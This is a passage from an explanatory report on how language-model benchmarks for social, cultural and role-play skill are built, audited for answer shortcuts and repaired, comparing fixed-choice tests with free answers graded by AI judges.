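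The behaviour scores are hard to interpret because the article defines them in two ways. In the main text, a model gets 2 points for respecting the culture but missing its goal, and 1 point for reaching its goal while ignoring the culture. The instructions for the judge, GPT-4o, swap these two scores. GPT-4o's own conversations received 1 point 50.4% of the time and 2 points 0.1% of the time. So in about half of its conversations, GPT-4o either reached its goal while ignoring the culture, by the main text's definition, or respected the culture but missed its goal, by the judge's instructions.

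Some of the values are prejudices, such as not wanting homosexuals or people with AIDS as neighbours. A model gets full marks for behaviour only if it acts in line with the value, so a low score might reflect refusal to act on the value rather than failure to understand it.

*SocialCC* compares knowledge and conduct in the same models and the same conversations. But it has no multiple-choice version, so it can't be used to check whether a model that picks the right gift from a list would also propose it. It does show that asking a model about a custom makes the task easier, and every multiple-choice item asks a question.

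### SI-Bench: analysing a message and answering it

*SI-Bench* (Huang, Zhao and Gao, 2025) compared understanding with replying in real conversations. Its 2,221 dialogues come from a Chinese social networking app, and each ends with a difficult message, such as a sarcastic remark, a refusal or a test of the other person's commitment. For 312 of these, eight models and one human expert (a graduate student with a background in psychology) analysed the message and replied to it. They also wrote a reply without the analysis. Three annotators scored each analysis and reply as 0, 5 or 10.

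| | Other person's motive | Own strategy | Reply after analysis | Direct reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 5.68 | 7.11 | 6.13 | 6.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.04 | 6.99 | 5.73 | 5.94 |
| GPT-4o | 5.63 | 7.06 | 5.07 | 4.54 |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro-Character | 2.63 | 6.25 | 4.63 | 5.00 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored over two points higher than the expert on the other person's motive, its cause and the emotion behind it. It scored slightly lower on strategy, and its best replies scored 5.94 against the expert's 6.40. Doubao-1.5-Pro-Character had by far the worst analysis of motives, yet its direct replies scored higher than GPT-4o's.

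If good analysis led to good replies, models that score higher on analysis should also score higher on replies. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between average analysis score and direct-reply score is about 0.43. With so few models, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

For every model and for the expert, annotators also preferred the direct reply to the one written after analysis. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the advice in the analysis was to change the topic. The reply that followed did so literally and awkwardly, while the direct reply moved the conversation on more naturally. The average scores are less consistent, since three models, including GPT-4o, scored higher after analysis.

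The difference between understanding and replying may be smaller than it looks. A perfect score for analysis requires deep insight, and the models wrote longer and more detailed analyses than the expert, who may have understood just as much but written less. The reply scores favour taking control of the conversation and showing charisma, which is only one idea of a good reply. A single expert is also a weak basis for judging people in general. The researchers give no margin of error for the 0.46-point difference in replies. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 3 and the two sets were independent, the margin would be about 0.47 points.

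*SI-Bench* used the same models and dialogues throughout, but the models wrote their analyses as free text, so it doesn't compare choosing with writing either. Picking a motive from a list would be easier than explaining it. If explaining a message only weakly predicts the quality of a reply, picking the explanation from a list probably wouldn't predict it much better.

### The case for fixed choices

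The best evidence for fixed-choice tests comes from the police scenarios of Yost and colleagues, in which each option represents one of six personality traits. They collected about four million answers from models playing invented officers, and their main results come from Gemma-3-4b, a small open model.

The officers' scores were very stable. The researchers repeated the test five times, and the intraclass correlation was between 0.87 and 0.99 for the six traits, where 1 means that every officer got the same trait score each time. The scores were also clearly related to the characters. For example, the "Reciprocator", a friendly officer who likes to mediate, chose more agreeable responses than the model did without a character.

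The scores also predicted results on other tests. Across 500 officers, those who chose agreeable responses more often did better on EmoBench, a test of emotional intelligence, with a correlation of 0.70. The correlation was 0.51 for an ordinary personality questionnaire, in which the officers rated statements about themselves. Officers who chose extraverted responses more often did worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, with a correlation of −0.79.

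These results are evidence that a model's choices in such tests are not mostly noise. They also suggest that choosing between actions is more informative than rating statements such as "I plan ahead and organize my work carefully".

High stability can coexist with a small effect on each choice. The officer's identity explained only 3.75% of the variation in the answers, and the scenario explained 38.9%. Averaging over many scenarios makes even a small effect measurable. With n scenarios, the reliability of an officer's average is roughly:

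> reliability = officer variance / (officer variance + remaining variance/n)

The published variances are 0.090 for the officer and 1.378 for the remainder. With these variances, an officer's average score has a reliability of 6% over one scenario and 95% over 300. A stable average can therefore show how an officer tends to answer a long test, but very little about what that officer will do in the next scene.

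Another doubt is that two options can describe much the same action and differ mainly in the reasons for it. In one of the original scenarios, an officer finds a shop door forced open, and backup is several minutes away. In both the honest and the conscientious option, the officer guards the perimeter and waits. The honest officer thinks that rules should apply to everyone, and the conscientious one values thorough procedure. A model that chooses between them is describing its character's motives as much as deciding what to do, and an observer who saw only the officer's actions might not know which option the model had picked.

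### What the correlations can establish

The 500 officers in the correlation study were characters, not separate models. The correlation of 0.70 shows that descriptions that make a model choose agreeable responses also tend to make it do better on EmoBench. It doesn't show that models with higher scores are better at role-play.

The models also answered EmoBench and TruthfulQA by choosing from options, so anything that changes how a model chooses could affect its scores on all three tests. For instance, a description of a lazy officer might make the model careless with every list of options. If a shared answering habit accounts for half the variance in each of two tests and the other half is unrelated, the scores will correlate at 0.5, even if the habit has no effect on what the model writes.

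The correlations for the separate traits are not independent. Officers can pick only one of six responses, so a higher share for one trait lowers the combined share of the others. Conscientious responses made up 56% of all choices on average. Their share had a correlation of −0.86 with the share of agreeable responses, and much of this must come from the format.

Even if EmoBench predicted good behaviour in conversation, the police test might not. Let x be the correlation between the police test and EmoBench, and y the correlation between EmoBench and good conversation. The correlation between the police test and good conversation can then lie anywhere in this range:

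> xy ± √((1 − x²)(1 − y²))

If x is 0.70 and y is a hypothetical 0.5, the range is 0.35 ± 0.62, or −0.27 to 0.97. The first correlation makes a positive link more plausible but doesn't establish one.

Employers can compare situational judgement tests with supervisors' ratings of people's work. Yost and colleagues have no comparable measure. They tested only single decisions and describe longer conversations as an open problem. If the officers had also spoken to a frightened witness, and people had rated what they said, a correlation of 0.70 between test scores and those ratings would be strong evidence that choosing a good reply predicts giving one.

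### Free answers need a judge

Defenders of multiple-choice tests can reply that free answers have to be graded. Human graders are slow and expensive, so most researchers use another language model as the judge. If that model misinterprets characters or cultures, its errors may distort the results more than a fixed list of options would.

*PersonaEval* tests whether a model can identify a speaker from two lines of dialogue, a skill it would seem to need to judge role-play. People were right 90.8% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 68.8%, and most others between 40% and 60%. Training models on role-play data did not help, but models built to reason at length did better.

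The gap probably overstates the weakness of AI judges. *PersonaEval* excludes every item on which Qwen-max, one of Alibaba's models, gave the right character more than 50% confidence. This left 28,565 of more than 110,000 items, selected for being hard for models but not for being hard for people. A judge of role-play also usually knows who is speaking and only has to decide whether the line suits that character. The models date from 2025, and three of them nearly always ranked the right character first or second. *PersonaEval* is also a multiple-choice test, so using it to argue against AI judges assumes that choosing an answer predicts how well a model judges.

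*JuICE* (2026) directly tests how well newer models spot cultural mistakes in stories, ideas and advice that models wrote for readers in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Forty-four native speakers marked the mistakes in 1,050 texts. Two AI judges did the same, and people checked everything that either had marked. This process identified 7,470 errors of language, culture or logic.

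Many of the cultural errors involve local expectations and associations rather than facts. In one story set in Bangladesh, a character goes to a coffee shop, but local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. In an Indonesian story, the pleasant smell of the city is jasmine, which Indonesian readers associate with funerals. Errors that need this kind of interpretation made up 46.5% of the errors people found, 39.1% of those a Gemini judge found, and 24.0% of those a GPT judge found.

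The researchers then tested other judges on the finished collection. Precision is the share of a judge's marks that identified real errors, and recall is the share of the real errors that the judge marked. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | 55% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48% | 52% | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | 36% | 0.44 |

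No judge found more than 48% of the errors that people had found. The task is strict, because a judge has to locate each error in a long text. An error also counted only if everyone checking it agreed, so some of the judges' false alarms may have been real problems. But a judge that misses half of what local readers notice could easily give an unsuitable reply full marks. The judges did better when the researchers gave them definitions and examples of the subtler errors.

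### When people disagree with each other

A judge can also disagree with people because people disagree among themselves. For *CuBEs*, 60 people, five from each of 12 countries, read short exchanges and decided whether the AI showed a fault such as stereotyping or flattery of a false belief, with yes, partially and no as the possible answers.

In one exchange, a user blames an illness on *usog*, a Filipino folk explanation. The AI rejects this but agrees to help log a visit alongside the symptoms. Respondents judged whether this help supports the false belief, and majorities in all 12 countries were lenient. None of the other 10 questions got the same majority answer in every country. When an AI mentioned a stereotype, majorities in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria judged it more strictly than those elsewhere.

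The best AI judge, Claude Opus 4.5, reached a weighted kappa of 0.633 with the human majorities. Weighted kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it gives partial credit for near misses. AI judges agreed most with people in the countries where people agreed most with each other. Some apparent judging errors may therefore reflect questions without a settled answer, but five people per country are too few to estimate how many.

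Fixed choices have the same problem, because the people who approve an answer key also have to decide what counts as good behaviour in Pakistan or the Philippines. Their advantage is that they decide in advance, about a limited number of replies. With 500 items of four options each, they can judge all 2,000 replies once. Ten models answering the same items freely produce 5,000 replies, and the next ten produce 5,000 more, so people can check only a sample.

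### Which error is worse

An AI judge's reliability depends heavily on what it has to find. In *SocialCC*, GPT-4o agreed with human annotators on 84% to 92% of the scores, far better than the results in *JuICE* would suggest. This is probably because its instructions named the custom, so it only had to check whether Kim mentioned funerals, not work out that lilies were a mistake. The comparison with human annotators covered 450 conversations and did not include GPT-4.1.

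Newer conversation tests give the judge similar help. In *CultureConverse* (2026), a simulated user gradually reveals what they want, and the judge can see all the hidden information. In *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (2026), which has 1,264 scenarios from five countries, the model reaches its goal only if it follows the right norms, taken from existing collections, and avoids offence. In *LiveCultureBench*, Pham, Qu and colleagues (2026) study when a judge is reliable enough to work alone and when it needs human supervision. Even with a checklist, the judge in CCBENCH often disagreed with human annotators.

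Random mistakes by a judge do limited damage. Suppose a judge is right with probability a, whether a reply is good or bad, and a model gives good replies with probability q. The judge will report this share of good replies:

> reported share = q × a + (1 − q) × (1 − a)

If a is 84%, a model with 70% good replies appears to have 63.6%, and one with 50% still appears to have 50%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 13.6, but the better model stays ahead, and testing more conversations makes the result more certain.

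A judge's systematic mistakes are worse, because they can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose one model makes cultural errors in 20% of its replies, all of them obvious, and another makes them in 30%, all of them subtle. A judge that catches 80% of obvious errors and 30% of subtle ones will report error rates of 16% and 9%. The second model will look better, and judging more conversations will only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Given the results in *JuICE*, this is a realistic worry.

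The gap between choosing and writing is also systematic, so adding more multiple-choice items can't reduce it. It is harder to detect than a judge's mistakes, which researchers can measure by having people mark a sample of the same replies. To find out whether a model's choices predict good replies, researchers first need replies from the model and then somebody to judge them. Justifying a multiple-choice test of role-play therefore eventually requires the kind of judgement the test was meant to avoid.

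The available figures don't measure the errors of multiple-choice tests and the errors of judges on the same scale. In *SOCIALEVAL*, the replies models wrote matched the options they chose only about half the time, although a reply that wasn't among the options may have been just as good. For a narrow question, such as whether Kim warned Mike about the lilies, a judge that knows the custom is probably the smaller risk, so free conversation is the better test. For tone, connotation and local detail, current judges miss so much that options checked by local people may be more trustworthy, though they show only which reply a model prefers and not whether it would have come up with that reply itself.

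## How to test and repair a benchmark

People can check whether an item's marked answer is correct, but this doesn't show whether a model needs the character's profile to choose it. To find out, a tester can give the model incomplete or altered versions of the items and compare its accuracy on them with its accuracy on the originals.

### The audit in order

A full audit has five steps:

1. Show the model only the options.
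2. Add the question.
3. Add the situation, but leave out the profile.
4. Show everything, but replace the profile with that of a character for whom a different option is correct.
5. Without a model, score simple rules such as "pick the longest option", "always pick A" and "pick the option that shares most words with the profile".

Suppose two invented benchmarks, Port and Starboard, have 400 four-option items each, and the same model scores 78% on both.

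| Test | Port | Starboard |
|---|---|---|
| Options only | 48% | 27% |
| Options and question | 50% | 31% |
| Situation, question and options, no profile | 70% | 38% |
| Whole item | 78% | 78% |
| Swapped profile, model picks the old key | 64% | 11% |
| Swapped profile, model picks the new key | 20% | 74% |
| Rule: longest option | 41% | 26% |

On Port, the model scores 23 points above chance when it sees only the options. The longest option is the correct answer in 41% of the items, so the writers should check option length first. Adding the question changes the score little, which is normal for a question like "Which reply would the cook give?" A large rise would suggest that the question contains a clue, such as the phrase "the blunt cook".

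The situation adds another 20 points. This gain may come from real social understanding, but it isn't evidence of role-play, because a sensible reply to a frightened sailor is often the correct answer whoever is speaking. The profile adds only eight points.

To judge whether an eight-point gain could be due to chance, the tester should count both the answers that change from wrong to right and those that change from right to wrong. If the profile corrects 52 answers and spoils 20, the net gain is 32 of 400, or eight points, with a margin of error of about four points. *KLEAR* (2026), a Korean benchmark, reports such counts. When its builders added what they call application statements to 209 items, the model K-EXAONE corrected 33 answers and spoiled nine.

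Swapping the profiles is most informative on Port, where the model still picks the old key 64% of the time, although that answer is now wrong, and picks the new key only 20% of the time. It can therefore be right about both characters on at most 20% of the items. On Starboard, it is right 78% of the time for one character and 74% for the other, so it must be right about both on at least 52% of the items (78% + 74% − 100%).

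Starboard's scores are what a benchmark builder should hope for, but people still need to answer the complete items. If people score 80%, the model is close to human level, but if they score 98%, it misses much that they understand.

### Removing the profile without leaving traces

Other parts of a prompt can reveal a character's personality even after the profile is removed. In ANIMASK, Zhang and colleagues replaced the profile with "You are a character in this story." They also removed the character's motivation and view of the other characters, which also reveal personality.

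If a prompt names a famous character, the model can answer from what it already knows about that character instead of relying on the prompt. *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* (2026) therefore replaces the character's name with a placeholder. But in its own example, Harry Potter's profile still lists his friends Ron and Hermione, and most models would recognize him from those names.

Removing one part at a time can also make a useful part look useless. When Gao and colleagues removed the long-term memories from their literary items, the accuracy of two trained Qwen models changed by no more than half a point. They suggest that the memories overlap with the profile. To check this, a tester would have to remove both and compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing the profile alone.

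A model's preference for certain positions can look like a leak in the options. Let qⱼ be how often the model picks position j, and gⱼ how often the key is there. The preference alone would earn:

> habit score = q₁g₁ + q₂g₂ + q₃g₃ + q₄g₄

Ovcharov subtracts this habit score from options-only accuracy. In his legal exam, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% without seeing the questions, which appears to be above chance. But it picked A for 92% of the items, and A was correct for 29%, so its habit score was 28.7%, leaving only half a point to explain.

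Rewording the prompt changed the scores by only a few points. Across five phrasings, GPT-5.6's options-only score ranged from 46.3% to 52.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 31.0% to 34.3%.

### Letting a model look for the rules

A tester can only score rules that somebody has thought of. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, had a language model propose them for eight theory-of-mind datasets. They showed it a small sample of items with the keys and asked it to list possible shortcuts. They then wrote each one as a short program and ran it on other items from the same dataset. They accepted a rule if its accuracy A satisfied:

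> A − A₀ ≥ 0.2

A₀ is the higher of the chance level and the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. The result also had to be statistically significant. New items matter because a model that proposes many rules will find some that fit a small sample by luck.

A second check looks for lexical cues, such as an option's length or the words it shares with the story. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

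> score = average over features of I(Z; Y) / H(Y)

Z is the feature, Y is whether an option is correct, I is their mutual information, and H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before Z is known. The score ranges from 0 (no connection) to 1 (a perfect connection). Zhong and colleagues flag a dataset if the score is at least 0.15 or if they accept any rule.

Both thresholds miss substantial cues. On a four-option benchmark with evenly distributed keys, a rule needs 45% accuracy to count, so Port's longest-option rule, which scores 41%, would go undetected.

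The lexical check can be even more lenient. Suppose the longest of four options is correct half the time, twice as often as chance. If the tester calculates the score option by option, the uncertainty about whether an option is correct falls from 0.811 to about 0.738 bits. That is a 9% reduction, so the score is 0.09, well below the threshold. Averaging across features can also hide a stronger cue, since one feature that scores 0.5 and four that score zero average 0.1.

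### What the flagged datasets have in common

Zhong and colleagues flagged four of the eight datasets.

| Dataset | Rules found | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | Name the object's location when the outermost person in the question left | 95% |
| ExploreToM | Name the only or most prominent room, or the last container mentioned | 87% |
| ToMi | Name the last container for "really" or "now", and the first for "beginning" | 75% |
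| FANToM | Say that a person knows something if their name is in the short context; reject any option with "does not provide" | 86% where the rules apply |

In the Hi-ToM question of what Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks, Nathan is the outermost person. The rule ignores Emma and Jack, yet it correctly answers 99% of the questions with three or four levels of belief. But models don't necessarily use it, since DeepSeek-R1 scored far below 95% in the tests by Gong and colleagues.

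Some rules are more damaging than others. FANToM's "does not provide" is a surface cue, because an option with that phrase is never correct in the two-option fact questions. But ToMi's rules are mostly the right way to answer. If a question asks where the apple really is, the last container is correct because the apple is there. Such questions check whether a model has followed the story, and a rule that solves them doesn't show that the questions about beliefs have shortcuts.

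Zhong and colleagues found that questions about what people know or where they think an object is were more prone to shortcuts than questions about intentions. Role-play items are closer to questions about intentions, but they have other cues. A model shown the Pinocchio item from SocialBench might propose the rule of choosing the reply whose punctuation matches the character's previous line. A tester could run that rule on all 1,063 style items in seconds.

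### Training on flagged data

Shortcuts in a benchmark do more harm when developers train models on its data. Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from 2024, on ExploreToM in three ways. Its accuracy on ExploreToM rose from 49.5% to between 93.2% and 96.4%, while its accuracy on Hi-ToM fell from 38.5% to between 31.3% and 32.5%. A 7B model showed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that such training gives a false impression of theory of mind.

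The rise is weak evidence of better social reasoning, because two simple rules reach 87%. The fall is harder to interpret, because Hi-ToM is also on the flagged list. A model that has learned to name the last container would do badly on questions that need an earlier one, which fits the researchers' explanation. But narrow training can lower scores on other benchmarks even when the data pass the audit. OpenToM and ToMATO both passed, yet ordinary training on OpenToM lowered a 7B model's ToMATO score from 67.5% to 56.8%. Reinforcement learning with written reasoning instead raised the score from 67.5% to 70.4%, so the training method matters as well as the data.

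### Pruning leaky items

The easiest repair is to delete the items whose correct answer can be guessed from the answers alone. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) did this in *Judging by the Cover*, using a version of TruthfulQA with 790 questions, each with one true and one false answer. They trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers, covering negation, hedging, length and vocabulary. Without the questions, it identified the true answer with 68.9% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The number of negations was the most useful feature.

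They then used a program to prune the pairs. In each round, it removed the pair whose answers differed most in the ways typical of the whole dataset, then refitted the classifier. It stopped when the classifier's AUC fell to 0.53 or below. AUC is the probability that the classifier rates a random true answer above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Finally, the program put back any pairs that did not raise the AUC above 0.53.

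This left 476 pairs, on which the classifier's accuracy was 52.2%. Refitting was necessary, because when the researchers ranked the pairs only once and removed them in that order, the AUC never fell below 0.58.

The 52.2% is low partly because the program kept removing pairs until this classifier failed. A separate experiment is better evidence. The researchers trained nine classifiers, built on language models, to recognise true answers, using either the full or the pruned dataset, then tested them on 131 new questions whose false answers had the wording typical of true ones. Five did significantly better after training on the pruned data. The one built on Phi-3.5-mini improved from 43.5% to 58.0%. The one built on Llama-3.2-3B reached only 45.0%, still below chance, so pruning had not removed all of that classifier's reliance on wording.

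Pruning hardly changed how the models ranked. Across 14 models, the rank correlation between scores on the full and pruned datasets was 0.915. For random subsets of the same size, the correlation with the full dataset averaged 0.961, and 8% of them were below 0.915.

*BenchMarker* reports a less serious problem with TruthfulQA. Its toolkit counts an item as having a shortcut only if models solve it from the options alone and fail to guess the original question. Models solved 83% of the TruthfulQA items without the question, but only 6% of items met both conditions. The two results are compatible because a model may be able to guess the question and still choose the answer by its negation, and *BenchMarker* would not count that item.

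A cue can also be part of the right answer. TruthfulQA is about misconceptions, so a true answer often has to deny something. In role-play, a blunt person's reply is often short, so pruning items by length could remove most of the blunt characters. Matched items avoid this because the same short reply is wrong when the character is talkative.

### Screening against one model

Test builders can also use a language model to decide what to remove, much as Sap and colleagues used a classifier for Social IQa. Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the options from 11,990 legal exam items, without the questions, in eight random orders. He rejected an item if Haiku chose the correct answer at least five times, which would happen by chance for 2.7% of items. This left 8,128 items.

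Simple length-based rules would have missed most of the leak. Choosing the option with the most words was right 30.1% of the time, and choosing the longest option was right 27.8% of the time, while Haiku averaged 38.3% during screening. Haiku apparently relied on which option sounded like real law.

Haiku's options-only score on the remaining items was 20.4%, but other models could still find many of the keys.

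| Model | Options only, after screening | Above its habit score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 26.5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 24.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 10.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 8.1 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.4% | −4.3 points |

The remaining models in the study scored within about three points of their habit scores. Screening against one model had therefore not stopped stronger models from finding answers from the options alone. It did remove items whose options gave away the answer, since GPT-5.6 scored 78.9% on a sample of the rejected items when shown only the options.

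The exam has been public since 2024, so models might have memorised it. To test this, Ovcharov hid one distractor and had models reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so almost word for word in 8.6% of cases, but it was no better at choosing the correct answers to those items, so memorisation doesn't seem to explain its success.

Haiku scored below chance because the screen kept items on which Haiku preferred a distractor. This selection biases the screened benchmark against Haiku. In a sample with the questions included, Haiku scored 80.5% on rejected items and 57.5% on accepted ones, while GPT-5.6 scored about 96% on both. Screening role-play items with one company's model could put that company's models at a disadvantage in the final ranking.

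Ovcharov recommends screening with models from several companies and accepting that fewer items will remain. If three independent screens each kept 68% of the items, only 31% would pass all three. The real figure would be higher because models tend to answer the same items correctly. Even after this screening, builders would have to repeat the options-only test whenever a stronger model appeared.

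### Changing the options

Replacing the distractors keeps every item but can reverse the bias. Ovcharov used correct answers from other questions as distractors, so all the options were real law. Sonnet 4.6's options-only score fell from 38.6% to 16.8% on 197 items. The replacements were similar to one another, so the key stood out.

If a model's favourite of four options is right 16.8% of the time, rejecting it and choosing at random among the other three would be right (100% − 16.8%)/3 = 27.7% of the time, less than three points above chance. That makes 16.8% less exploitable than 38.6%, though Ovcharov considers them equally exploitable because a model could reverse its choice. The larger problem is that a model loses marks for a preference unrelated to the question.

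He also found a law exam, LEXam, on which GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 scored only 22.8% when shown the options without the questions. Its options are references such as "i and iii" to statements in the question, so they mean nothing alone. This format would not stop models from using shortcuts on a role-play test. If the writer moved the cook's four replies into the situation and made the options "reply i" to "reply iv", a model shown only the options would have to guess and would score 25%, but a model taking the whole test could still pick the longest reply. To detect this, the tester would have to show the replies and hide the rest of the situation.

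Rewriting all the options in the same form is a better way to remove a cue. In one *KLEAR* item, about supports for underground excavations, the correct answer was the only long and detailed option. The revised item describes the planned use of all four facilities in the same way, so the model has to compare them on the intended point.

Rewriting test items can introduce new faults. Language models wrote extra distractors for MMLU-Pro, a revision of the knowledge test MMLU. According to *BenchMarker*, the share of items with a distractor that was also correct rose from 10% to 22%. For one question about a change in atomic number, the correct answer was "zero" and a new distractor was "does not change".

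Language models can fix some of a question's writing errors when told what they are, but they often add new ones. *BenchMarker* gave three models TruthfulQA items to rewrite, with a list of each item's writing errors. The share of items with two or more errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but 56% to 68% of the rewritten items had a new error. The exact shares are uncertain because language models detected the errors, and their judgements agree only moderately with people's.

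### ToMBench-Hard

The most ambitious repair is to write harder items from scratch. *Social-R1* (Wu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) introduces 800 questions about beliefs, desires, emotions, intentions, knowledge and indirect speech. Many resemble a familiar puzzle but have a different answer, so a model that gives the usual answer gets them wrong.

In one puzzle, Mary and Mike see a hammer on a transparent box. Mike leaves, Mary moves the hammer into the box, and Mike returns. The question is where Mary thinks Mike believes the hammer is. Mike can see the hammer through the box, whereas in the usual version he can't see the move and believes the hammer is where he left it.

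The researchers compared scores on ToMBench-Hard with scores on ToM-RL, an easier public test.

| Who answered | ToM-RL | ToMBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87% | 61% |
| o3 | 88% | 59% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 56% |
| Human experts | not reported | 89% |

Wu and colleagues call the models' high scores on the easier test a "shortcut illusion". The human score is good evidence that people can answer most of the new questions and that the models of 2025 often missed those answers. But this does not prove that the models used shortcuts on the easier test. They could have solved the easier questions by proper reasoning and failed the new ones because those require more of it.

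The drop would be 19 points instead of 29 if it were measured from o3's score of 78% on the original ToMBench. There is no human score for ToM-RL, so we don't know how much harder people find the new test.

Some of the drop may come from doubtful answer keys. In one item, Isabella loves rainforests and wildlife, while her mother prefers museums. Isabella invites Ethan on a trip, and the keyed answer is a museum and heritage tour. DeepSeek-R1 chose a rainforest trek, which seems at least as sensible. The key would make sense if Ethan were the one who liked museums, but the story doesn't include his tastes.

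The intention items need checking most. GPT-5 scored 26% on them, about chance level with four options, while people scored 90%. Either the traps worked extremely well, or the answer keys could follow a convention the models don't use. Reading the items on which several strong models chose the same wrong answer would help distinguish between these explanations.

### A fair test of a rewrite

To show that models use shortcuts on an easier test, researchers need to rewrite each item twice, once to remove the suspected cue and once to change the wording but keep the cue. Suppose a model scores 88% on the originals, 82% on the rewrites with the cue and 64% on those without it. Rewording alone lowers the score by six points, so removing the cue accounts for the other 18. People should score about the same on all three versions. If they don't, the rewriting has changed the difficulty.

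Zhong and colleagues came close to this design. They had GPT-5 change a decisive word in a story, such as "like" to "dislike", so that the correct answer changed too. A model after ordinary training scored 83.1% on the original OpenToM stories and 66.0% on the altered ones. The smallest possible share of its original successes that survived the change is:

> (0.831 + 0.660 − 1)/0.831 = 59%

The figure was 79% for a model trained to reason before answering. Builders of role-play tests could do the same by changing "blunt" to "gentle" in the profile. People would need to check the results, because some changes in this experiment left more than one reasonable answer.

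### The price of each repair

| Repair | Coverage | Difficulty | Comparability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning by wording | Lost 40% of the TruthfulQA pairs | Can change with the mix of items | Old scores can be recalculated from saved answers |
| Screening with a model | Lost 32% of the legal items | Higher for most models tested | Recalculation is possible, but the ranking is biased against the screening model |
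| Replacing or rewriting options | Keeps every item | Can rise or fall | Every model has to take the test again |
| Writing new items | Can add missing situations | Usually higher by design | No link to old scores without shared or paired items |

Screening can remove a larger share of items from some categories than from others, which the total number lost doesn't show. Screening kept 74% of the administrative law items but only 61% of those on general legal knowledge. In a role-play test, the same process might remove most of the kind characters and leave most of the cruel ones, so builders should count the remaining items by type of character, culture and situation.

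Builders who change the answer options can keep new scores partly comparable with old ones by leaving, say, 100 sound items unchanged. If a model's score stays the same on those items but falls on the others, the repair is the likely cause. If it falls on both, the prompt, the scoring or the model itself has probably changed.

Repairing shortcuts may also be less urgent than repairing badly written items. *BenchMarker* estimates that 23% of Social IQa items have shortcuts, but ten models averaged 80% both on these items and on the rest. They averaged 79% on items with two or more writing errors and 97% on the others. Across 12 benchmarks, removing the items with shortcuts didn't change the ranking of the models, while removing the badly written ones changed it more than removing items at random. These benchmarks don't test role-play, where the more urgent repair could be different.

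### What a benchmark paper should report

Many papers give readers little to check. Of 39 multiple-choice datasets that *BenchMarker*'s researchers surveyed, 23% reported no quality control at all. For a role-play benchmark, the paper should include:

- the standard of correctness, the source of each key, and the number of people who agreed with it;
- the chance level and the scores of simple rules, including always giving the same answer;
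- each model's score with the options only, with the question, without the profile and with a swapped profile;
- the habit score for each options-only result, as Ovcharov recommends;
- human scores on the whole items, and preferably on the incomplete ones too;
- the number of replies without a readable answer, and how the program scored them;
- margins of error that allow for items about the same character;
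- the number of items removed or rewritten, the reasons, and the scores before and after.

The builders should also give the benchmark a version number and release the individual votes and the models' raw replies. With the raw replies, anyone could quickly find out why Llama-3.2-1B scored below chance on RPEval's yes/no items.
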